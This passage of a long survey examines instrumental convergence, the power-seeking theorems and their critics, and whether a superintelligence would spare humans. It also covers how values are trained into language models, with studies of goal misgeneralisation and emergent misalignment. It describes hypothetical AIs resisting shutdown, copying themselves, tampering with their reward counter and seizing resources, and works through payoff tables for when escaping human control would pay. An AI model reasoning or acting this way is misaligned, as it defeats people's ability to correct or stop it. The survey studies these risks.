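The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gives the harmless-sounding example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a lecture transcript, he predicts that unless engineers design it very carefully, the robot will resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He intends his argument to cover any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however people build it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) calls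 these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom turned the idea into a general thesis in 2012 and added many exceptions.

Survival is the simplest case. A chess-playing robot can't play while it is off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it puts no value on its own existence. Bostrom adds that this holds only if the agent's goal concerns the future and the agent can do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) suggests that a system would spread copies of itself widely, so that losing one mattered less. The system would usually still protect itself, because it could be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of its copies' commitment.

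An agent also has a reason to keep its final goal, since it is less likely to achieve that goal if it later wants something else. Omohundro imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the goal matters even more than survival, because a program loses little if an exact copy with the same goal takes over. But an agent might sometimes have a reason to change its goal. It might acquire a desire for revenge, and let others see it, to deter attacks, or delete part of a complicated goal to save memory. Bostrom compares this to people deciding to have a child they don't yet value, expecting to love it for its own sake later.

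A machine may protect a goal that its designers did not intend. If the chess robot's goal is to make the number in its win counter as large as possible, it can change the number without playing chess. Omohundro likens this to rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their brains' pleasure centres and refused food. Even a robot that only changed its own counter would have a reason to stop anyone from resetting it.

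Greater ability helps with most goals too. A better algorithm would improve every later game a chess robot plays, so Omohundro expects self-improvement to be very hard to prevent. If engineers gave the robot an aversion to changing its code, it might build a second program to do it. He also expects the robot to remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever without ending up better off. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent may never meet a situation that exposes its inconsistencies, and thinking uses resources. For example, the larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

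Acquiring resources is the goal most likely to bring a machine into conflict with people. Omohundro's chess robot could use more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. Bostrom argues that with advanced technology, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to build defences for it, or computers to plan its future. Self-replicating space probes would let it gather this material with little effort, since one successful launch could start a chain of others. Agents without such technology, or with equally powerful rivals, might not find expansion worthwhile.

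### From resources to people

Chalmers describes a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence. He concludes that nobody could expect humans to survive in the long run. He doesn't describe how they would die out, but the system's laboratories could take up land and electricity that people need.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model of this kind of situation. They divide the universe into n regions, and the agent's total utility is

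U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ,

where each term depends only on the state in which one region ends up. The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it does in one region can produce resources for use in another.

If Chalmers's science machine cared about observatories in Chile and was indifferent to Belgium, it might cover Belgian farmland with solar panels that take 10 units of energy and eventually return 30. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a project that returns at least as much as it uses a "cheap lunch". They prove that adding one in a region the agent is indifferent to never makes its plan worse, provided the agent had the starting resources to spare. Here the plan gets better if the observatories can use the extra 20 units, regardless of what happens to the farmers.

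The physicist Frank Tipler has made the hopeful suggestion that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. But in the model, Belgium's energy is still useful to the machine even if resources are abundant elsewhere. Whether the machine gains from taking it depends on how many units it uses to install the panels. If the Belgians could resist so effectively that installation took 40 units, the machine would do better to stay away.

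Bostrom points out in a footnote that people could also be a threat to the machine, or a source of raw material. He warns that a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of π might cooperate for years because cooperation produced more digits. Once it expected more digits from destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

### The power-seeking theorems

These arguments consider particular goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a result about most goals. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each state carries a reward. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. They asked which actions would be optimal under most ways of assigning rewards to states.

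Consider an agent that can either accept shutdown, which leads to one permanent end state, or stay on. If it stays on, it can settle permanently in a library, a garden or a workshop. It cares only about where it ends up. Its goal gives each of the four end states a value, and the values are independent random draws from the same distribution. Leaving ties aside, each end state has a 1 in 4 chance of being the best. Three of them lie behind staying on, so

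P(staying on is optimal) = 3/4.

If the agent could reach 999 end states by staying on, the probability that it would stay on would be 99.9%. Even without a fear of death, it would stay on because the end state it ranks highest is probably one it can't reach after shutdown.

Turner and colleagues can make their argument without random draws. They can start from any set of values, such as 10 for the library, 6 for the garden, 3 for the workshop and 1 for shutdown, and shuffle these numbers among the states. In 18 of the 24 possible arrangements, the 10 falls on one of the three states that require staying on. Their theorems show that, in suitable environments and for any set of values, at least as many arrangements favour a larger group of end states as favour a smaller one. They illustrate this with Pac-Man. If going left means immediate death and other directions lead to thousands of possible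 futures, most ways of assigning rewards favour survival, even though most are nothing like the game's real scoring.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it roughly by the best result an agent can get, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the reward for each end state is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single end state can expect 1/2, one that can choose the best of two can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4. Keeping options open therefore increases power in this sense.

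The argument depends on counting every shuffling of the values equally, so that the shutdown state is no more likely to have a high value than any other. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice. If designers could ensure that shutdown always had a value between 0.8 and 1, while the other three values still fell anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown would be the best choice about 74% of the time. Turner and colleagues reply that it may be hard to specify rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

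The agent also has to care about the distant future. If it cared only about the next state, the library, garden and workshop would not affect its choice. It would compare the shut-down state with the first room it would enter if it stayed on, and each would be equally likely to be better.

Real systems seldom find the best possible policy, but Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depends only on the expected utility of the outcomes. Still, neither set of theorems proves that machines would overpower people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, and say they don't yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking takes power away from others.

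### Survival without a survival instinct

In 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador also argued from evolution that intelligent machines needn't share the human drives to survive and dominate. They may well be right, but the chess robot doesn't need a built-in drive to protect itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) observes that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play while it is off. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people feel no urge to fill in a tax return but do it to avoid trouble, and a machine might likewise protect itself without any urge to survive.

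LeCun gave a stronger reply in an online debate that year. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off on the way. LeCun answered that the robot no longer has that reason once it delivers the coffee, and that designers would have to be very foolish to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. His reply doesn't refute Omohundro's reasoning, but limits it to machines that haven't finished what they were built or told to do.

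Bostrom thinks that even a small goal might never be finished. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then keep gathering resources to recheck its count, because there would always be a slight chance of a mistake. But he says this would happen only if checking had no relevant downside and the machine had no better use for its resources. A designer could also tell the machine to stop once it was 99.9% sure. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* similarly argues that anyone who argues from convergence should explain what it takes to "promote" a goal. It is far from obvious that a tiny gain in certainty gives a machine a reason to seize more resources.

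### What random goals can and can't show

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow (2024) tests Bostrom's thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown, and asking what she would tend to do if they were random. He finds that she would tend to keep her present desires, keep more choices open for later and leave less to chance. He doesn't find a general tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources.

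A small example shows where the preference for certainty comes from. Sia can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and the value she places on each outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, and an average is less likely to be extreme than a single value, so the toss is the best choice about 29% of the time, compared with 35% each for A and B.

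That bias is real but slight, and it doesn't amount to a plan to wipe people out. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reports Gallow's point that disempowering humanity might reduce Sia's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. Someone could reply that people are unpredictable, so getting rid of them would leave less to chance. But the attempt would itself be extremely risky for any agent that wasn't almost certain to win.

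Thorstad objects to counting states. He replaces the single shut-down state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In the example with the library, garden and workshop, suppose that Dreamland has nine states, in each of which the agent counts a different flock of sheep. Nine of the twelve end states are now in Dreamland, so by the same reasoning an agent with random values would enter it three times in four. Either engineers can solve the problem by offering machines Dreamland, or a clever machine would recognise that nine ways of counting sheep are much the same as being off. In that second case, Thorstad argues, nobody can predict what the machine will choose from the number of states.

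He adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options doesn't make him any more likely to harm her. Having these values also doesn't mean he could easily have had them the other way round, because the way he acquired his values made some far more likely than others. The same may be true of a machine that learned its values from reasonably good training.

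These criticisms greatly weaken the theorems as predictions, but they don't refute Omohundro's argument. A machine whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips doesn't have random values. It would rate every state in Dreamland at zero, because none of them contains any paperclips, and it would stay out. More steel would let it make more paperclips, whatever is true on average across all possible goals. Its behaviour follows from the kind of goal it has, so the critics have shown that people can't predict catastrophe without assuming something about the machine's goals.

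### Wanting some power and wanting all of it

Thorstad finds three claims in discussions of instrumental convergence. The first, "goal realization", is that things like money and power would help with a wide range of goals. The second, "goal pursuit", is that a wide range of agents would probably seek them. The third, "catastrophic goal pursuit", is that agents would probably seek them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. The argument for danger depends on the third claim, but in his definition Bostrom only infers the second from the first, and does not specify how strongly agents would seek these things.

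Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people who want some power wouldn't want to rule the world. So anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that a machine would be almost entirely indifferent to what its plans did to people.

This is a good objection to the idea that any intelligent agent would be dangerous. But according to the orthogonality thesis, a machine could be indifferent to people, and such a machine would by definition be unmoved by what happens to them. Thorstad replies that possibility is not enough. In an earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), he complains that theorists often imagine a machine wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to understand why it shouldn't. But as the Go machine showed, understanding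 why people object to something is different from caring about the objection.

### Whether an agent must keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, separately challenge one item on Bostrom's list by denying that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. An agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal. A woman who intends to run a marathon but never trains is irrational, but if she gives up the marathon, she can skip training without inconsistency. This example fits the well-known "wide-scope" view of rationality, which Way defends in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*. On that view, people must either intend the necessary means to their ends or not intend those ends, so giving up the end satisfies the rule just as well as taking the means does.

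Southan and colleagues may be right that rationality permits an agent to drop a goal, but predicting whether it will do so also depends on how it makes decisions. Häggström's paperclip machine refuses to change its goal to protecting ecosystems because it judges the change by how many paperclips would result. It would not object once the change was made, but it has to decide beforehand, while its goal is still to make paperclips. The timing argument fits agents whose goals fade without such a calculation, as when someone gradually loses interest in stamp collecting.

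A machine that didn't protect its goals from change would be safer in one important way, because its makers could correct it more easily. But as long as it had a goal, it would still have the usual reasons to keep running and gather resources.

### Systems with no goals of their own

Some critics say that present AI systems don't want anything. A chatbot that writes an answer and stops has no unfinished project to protect. Thorstad notes that arguments for convergence usually assume, perhaps wrongly, that AI agents have goals and try to achieve them as fully as possible. He also distinguishes what engineers reward during training from what the finished system tries to do, if anything. A system rewarded for keeping people on a website needn't have acquired that as a goal.

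This objection counts against treating every AI system as a chess robot. But people also give AI systems long tasks and let them plan and act on their own, and the reasoning about means applies to assigned goals too. If a company tells a system to finish a five-year construction project and the system reliably finds ways around every obstacle, it matters little to a person in the way whether the system truly wants the building. A system that only imitates a very determined manager could do the same things. The objection is therefore strongest for systems that only answer questions, and much weaker for the machines in Good's explosion, which must carry out long research projects to design their successors.

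### When harming people would pay

A final example shows how much the step from indifference to harm depends on circumstances. A machine makes 100 tonnes of paperclips a year and cares about nothing else. At the start of each year there is some chance that people will switch it off for good. It can leave them alone, or make one attempt at the outset to put itself beyond their control. If the attempt fails, they switch it off at once and it makes nothing. If it succeeds, nobody interferes again. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than

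(expected output if it leaves people alone) ÷ (output if the attempt succeeds).

| How long the goal lasts | Yearly chance of shutdown | Expected output if it leaves people alone | Output if the attempt succeeds | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 99 tonnes | 100 tonnes | 99% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 9,900 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | 9.9% |
| 1,000 years | 0.01% | 95,200 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes | 95% |
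| 1,000 years, and people hold steel that would double its output | 0% | 100,000 tonnes | 200,000 tonnes | 50% |

A machine with a one-year goal has almost nothing to gain from fighting people. If its goal lasted a thousand years, it would lose about nine-tenths of its output to the same small yearly risk of shutdown, so even a poor chance of escaping that risk would be worth taking. It would still need enough power to have that chance, and a machine that expected to succeed only 5% of the time would leave people alone in every row of the table. A machine would also gain nothing by acting against people unless they could interfere with it or had something it could use, such as steel.

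Even when all these conditions hold, the machine may have a less harmful option. It could escape shutdown by copying itself to a distant computer, and it might find steel that nobody else wanted. It would harm people only if doing so served its goal better than the alternatives, or if the harm was a side effect it had no reason to avoid.

In all four rows, the machine gives no weight to people. If it considered overpowering humanity as bad as losing 200,000 tonnes of paperclips, it wouldn't try in any of them. But if its goal lasted 10,000 years, with a 1% risk of shutdown each year, success would gain it about 990,000 tonnes, far more than the penalty. A fixed amount of concern for people therefore protects them only while the machine has less than that to gain. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping" and doubts that anyone has shown that real systems would be so badly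 misaligned.

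## Whether a superintelligence might keep humans alive without caring about them

In the last example, the paperclip machine left people alone whenever attacking them wouldn't have produced more paperclips. Some writers expect this to be the usual case, and think people could therefore live safely beside a superintelligence that cared nothing for them. It might find it useful to obey the law, or gain more by trading with people than by robbing them. Or people might use so little of what it wanted that it wouldn't bother to take their share.

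### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that people should care more about whether AI systems obey the law than about whether those systems share human values. He pointed out that someone who has to emigrate looks for a country with work, cheap goods and protection from robbery and violence, rather than checking how its inhabitants answer surveys about values. So long as AI systems aren't vastly more capable than people, the best ones to live with would be productive and would settle disputes in court. Later, when people have few skills that anyone would pay for, they would be more like pensioners who retire abroad and can live on their savings, provided the locals respect their property.

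Hanson hoped that AI systems would deal with people under the same law they used to keep the peace among themselves. They may well want such a law. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with one another as well as with people.

Chalmers replied in a footnote to his 2010 paper that an AI much more powerful than people, with sufficiently different values, would have little incentive to obey human laws. He thought its own laws might protect people no better than human laws protect ants.

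People, unlike ants, can make contracts with the beings that might displace them. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson proposes that courts strictly enforce retirement and bequest contracts, in which an older generation saves for its later years and pays a younger one to preserve old loyalties. If this practice were deeply entrenched, later AI systems would hesitate to break these contracts for fear that other contracts would fail too. Hanson accepts that this wouldn't work in every scenario.

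Hanson's argument would fail if the AI systems could cheat people without losing one another's trust. Human governments have often robbed one group while enforcing contracts among everyone else. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) quote a historian's account of the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated everything its victims owned and used the money to find more victims. Foreign merchants couldn't recover loans to people it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. Contracts broke down, much as Hanson predicts, but that didn't stop the Inquisition. A single superintelligence with no rivals would not need to keep anyone's trust.

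AI systems could also harm people without breaking any law, if they controlled the law. A reader commenting on Hanson's post imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere, because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise everyone who already needed oxygen, but anybody born later would have to buy it at the market price. Property rights don't help much if the majority can change what people own or what their savings will buy.

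### Rights for AI systems

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, look for a law that an AI would have its own reasons to keep. They consider an AI of at least human ability whose goals conflict with those of its owners. Under present law, the owners may switch it off or reprogramme it whenever they like, so it has a reason to attack first, and they have a reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the situation with invented payoffs:

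| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the humans do, the AI gets more by attacking, and the same is true for the humans. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

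Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, since it already expects to be switched off. A treaty against fighting wouldn't help either, because no court would be left to hear the case after one side broke it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that giving the AI a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right moves some of the payoff from humans to an obedient AI. The AI must get more than the 1,000 units it could get by fighting, and humans must keep more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. That is possible if there are 5,000 units to divide, but not if there are 3,999.

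They propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. A side that attacks gives up all its future trades. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 trades would bring each side more than the 5,000 units it could have won by a surprise attack.

They also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, the two groups have less conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side was vastly more capable than the other.

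The model is weaker than Salib and Goldstein suggest. They write that trade would become the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. But in their own figures, a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. If the whole series of trades were worth 6,000, trading would be the better choice only for a side that thought the other at least 50% likely to keep the peace.

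They also say that if the players valued later trades less, it would generally just take more trades to make peace worthwhile. But if each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, and a surprise attack would look better however many trades were possible.

A larger problem is that the winner's payoff stops at 5,000, while a real winner could keep using whatever it had seized. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could turn the atoms in their bodies into a better trading partner. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal protects people in the long run only if human work remains valuable to AI systems.

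### When trade pays less than robbery

Human work could remain valuable even if machines did everything better. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making one of two goods, A or B:

| | A per hour | B per hour | A given up to make one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| **Human** | 1 | 4 | ¼ |

The AI is better at making both, but the human gives up less A for each B, which economists call a comparative advantage. If they trade at half an A for each B, the human can make 4 B and sell them for 2 A, which is 1 A more than the human could have made alone. The AI would have given up 4 A to make those 4 B itself, so it saves 2 A. Both would still gain if the AI became a thousand times better at making both goods, because it would still give up 1 A for each B.

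This calculation assumes that the human is alive to trade. But staying alive for that hour takes food, land and energy, which the AI might have a use for. Suppose the same resources could run the AI for a tenth of an hour. It would then make 10 A, five times what it saves by trading. Even if the human worked for nothing, the AI would save only 4 A. The AI therefore does better by taking the resources, unless it loses more than 8 A in taking each hour's worth.

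Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* makes the same point about horses. Comparative advantage didn't save them when cars arrived, because their work wasn't always worth the hay needed to keep them alive. It also didn't save the Native Americans' land, because trade with them wasn't necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land.

Salib and Goldstein see this danger. They concede that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". They are more hopeful about an AI short of specialised computer chips, which people don't need to survive. It might pay people to maintain its machines so that it could spend all its computing time on something else, such as finding prime numbers. But factories make chips using minerals and electricity, so an AI short of chips would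 have a reason to build more factories, which might compete with people for land and power. Trade can protect people while such expansion is slow or difficult, but a superintelligence could probably speed it up.

People could also try to make robbery less attractive to an AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest an automatic system that would destroy resources the AI valued if it ever took over. That would work only if the AI couldn't disable the system first and valued those resources more than everything it could gain by taking over.

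### The price of a little sunlight

Another hope, which Frank Tipler shares, is that a superintelligence could get so much elsewhere that it would leave people alone. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of about 6,400 kilometres at a distance of 150 million. Dividing the area of the disc by the area of a sphere with that larger radius gives the share of sunlight that reaches Earth:

π(6,400)² ÷ 4π(150,000,000)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

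Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost none of the energy.

Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence wouldn't have a reason to keep humans alive just because doing so would take a tiny fraction of its resources. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which Yudkowsky puts at $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to give any particular stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Even if he spent his whole fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more things he could buy. Soares adds that a machine could take Earth's energy as well as the rest of the solar system's, and that it might prefer not to leave people free to build a rival superintelligence.

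If the machine gives people no weight at all, this reply succeeds, because even the smallest sacrifice needed to spare them would outweigh the value it places on them. But very little concern might be enough. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay a machine's industrial expansion by less than a month, and would take well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually use. A machine that valued human survival at a millionth of those resources would be willing to give up more than a thousand times the amount needed.

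The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar case in a comment beneath Soares's post. He argued that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people willingly spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on honouring gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He finds it hard to be confident that a machine would have no such minor preferences about the civilisation that created it. Soares answers that making a machine care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of alignment. They largely agree about what a completely indifferent machine would do, but disagree about how likely one is. That depends on whether people can instil a slight concern for humans in a machine, or it might pick one up by accident.

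A superintelligence that didn't care about humans might still keep them alive if someone else made it worthwhile, since this would take few resources. Redwood Research mentions the possibility that the machine will one day meet aliens who want humans to survive and will give it something in return. A reader objected that the aliens would have to mind the loss of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it. There is no evidence that such aliens exist, so this possibility gives little reason to expect humans to survive.

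### When a slight concern isn't enough

The estimate of a billionth assumes a patient machine with no competitors. If the machine valued everything 1% less for each month it had to wait, it would lose 1% of the value it expected from a month's delay, which is ten million times as much as a billionth.

Competition between AI systems could make each of them lose even more resources by keeping humans alive. Suppose two AI systems of equal size both double in size every month until they have used up all the available resources. If one of them pauses for a month to keep Earth habitable, it will be half the size of the other and will end up with a third of the total instead of half. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

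The takeover itself could also kill people. A machine only slightly stronger than humanity might need to kill a large part of it to win, and slight concern for people wouldn't outweigh the risk of losing. Taking all this into account, Redwood Research guesses that if misaligned AI systems took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Redwood Research calls its notes "pretty low-effort", and other writers give very different figures, so these numbers are little more than one informed person's opinion.

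### Survival without welfare

A machine that spared people for any of these reasons would have no further reason to make their lives good. Under Hanson's laws, it would owe them only what they already owned or had a contract for. Salib and Goldstein think trade might make people rich, since the machines could pay in medicines and scientific discoveries. But in the example with goods A and B, both sides gain at any price for a unit of B between a quarter of an A and one A. If billions of people competed to sell B to a few machines, the price might fall close to a quarter of an A, leaving people barely better off than without trade. The machines would also have no reason to support anyone too old or too ill to work.

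A superintelligence that only slightly wanted to keep people alive might give them even less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone's body going. That is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, although growing food normally would take much more. The Redwood notes point out that a machine that wanted only to prevent extinction could therefore boil the oceans and keep people in shelters. It might even decide that copies of people's minds on a computer would use fewer resources.

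The beings a superintelligence kept might not be the people alive today. Soares thinks a machine is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation of them. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

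## Whether concern for humans can be trained into AI

Law, trade and the fact that keeping people alive takes few resources protect humans from an indifferent superintelligence only in some circumstances. People wouldn't have to rely on these protections if developers could give the superintelligence a lasting concern for humans. Developers already try to give language models good values, and their results are the best available evidence on whether this is possible, although no current model is a superintelligence.

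### How values get into a language model

A language model starts as a network that learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing. To continue a story about a boy who finds a lost wallet, it has to learn what people do with lost wallets and what they think of those who keep them. But that writing also includes propaganda and the boasts of murderers, and the network learns to continue those too. At this stage it can imitate many sets of values but has no settled values of its own.

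Developers then train it on ratings. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts which one they will prefer. In the usual version,

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%; if A scores two points more than B, it is 88%. The developers adjust the language model until its answers score highly. They may also use written principles. Anthropic, which calls its set a constitution, has trained Claude partly by having a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to such principles.

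Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until its behaviour looks right. Engineers never write a goal into the model directly, and nobody can yet reliably tell from the numbers what goal it has, if any.

The goal an AI learns may therefore differ from the intended one. *IABIED Book Review*, which reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives an example from 2022. Researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had earned the same reward throughout training, so the rewards did not favour the intended goal over the other.

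Ratings are ambiguous in the same way. A model that says what is true and a model that says what the rater believes get the same score whenever the rater is right. Researchers can easily fix the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin during training. It is much harder to distinguish a model that cares about people from one that behaves well only while people can correct it. The two would act differently only if they had the power to ignore correction. Developers can stage such a situation, but a clever enough model might realise that it was staged.

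### Evolution, breeding and human writing

Yudkowsky and Soares expect this kind of failure on a far larger scale, and they argue from evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people came to want the things that had that effect, such as sweet food and sex, rather than the spread of their genes. They have since invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. A machine rewarded for being helpful might likewise come to want something that merely accompanied helpfulness in training, which a superintelligence could then get without helping anyone. The equivalent of a sweetener might be the improved imitation of humans that Soares expects. A review in Lawfare quotes the book's warning that nobody can get the AI they want "just by training it to be nice and hoping".

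One criticism is that natural selection is the wrong comparison for AI training. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* (the standard method of adjusting a network) points out that breeders shape their animals' environment, just as developers choose what a model reads. Breeders of guide dogs can pick calm parents and test the puppies in traffic. This is a fairer picture of training, and guide dogs are generally very good with people. But no breeder has had to manage a dog more intelligent than the breeder, so the comparison gives little reason to be confident about a superintelligence.

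Another difference is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection couldn't attach their desires to it. A language model already has a concept of kindness from human writing, so training may only have to connect its behaviour to that concept. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *If AIs are trained on human data*, part of their book's online supplement, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the benefit of human data to asking a million monkeys with typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the whole play. The odds improve astronomically, but the monkeys will still never type it. This comparison assumes the point in dispute, because monkeys hit keys at random, while developers reward some behaviour and not the rest.

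Hanson argues in his review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, that human descendants will also have different values. If any change in values is a catastrophe, humanity faces one with or without AI. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares would call such changes minor because descendants keep human DNA.

The evolutionary argument shows that a process can reward one thing and produce a creature that wants another. But evolution is a single case, in which nobody chose the target, watched the results or corrected them, so it can't support near-certainty that developers will fail. The mismatch was also only partial, because many people who use contraception still want children and love them.

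### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Las Vegas that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, presents this as a way to counter AI systems' tendency to seek more control. Hinton thought keeping machines permanently subservient wouldn't work. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* (2025), his model was a mother led by her child, because there the less intelligent one guides the more intelligent.

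Hinton admitted that the technical details were unclear. In a separate session, Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, called the proposal "the wrong way to frame it" and argued for "human-centered AI", according to TMTPost's *'Godfather of AI' Warns Superintelligence May Wipe Out Humanity* (2025).

The proposal describes a result but no way to achieve it. Hinton attributed a mother's care to biology and social pressure, and a machine has no such biology. A mother may also be devoted to her own children and pay little attention to anyone else's. And she overrules her toddler for the toddler's own good, so people cared for in this way might be safe and well but wouldn't be in charge.

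He does have a good answer to the worry that a superintelligence would rewrite itself and lose the instinct. He said that a caring AI mother wouldn't want to lose it, because she wouldn't want people to die. Häggström reasons the same way about the paperclip machine, but here the conclusion favours humanity. The argument applies only once someone has given the AI the instinct.

### Insecure code and a taste for crime

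An experiment published by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 suggests that a model's values can easily go wrong. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, by giving it a little extra training on 6,000 requests for computer code, paired with answers that had security flaws. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

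*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one version of the Chinese model Qwen, and didn't arise when the code was secure. It also largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, so the flaws alone can't explain the change. One explanation is that the model treats its examples as evidence about the kind of character who would write them. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably dishonest in other ways, but writing them for a class is no sign of dishonesty.

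Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then asked each fine-tuned model 44 unrelated questions. Models trained on wrong answers in any of the subjects became broadly misaligned, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank.

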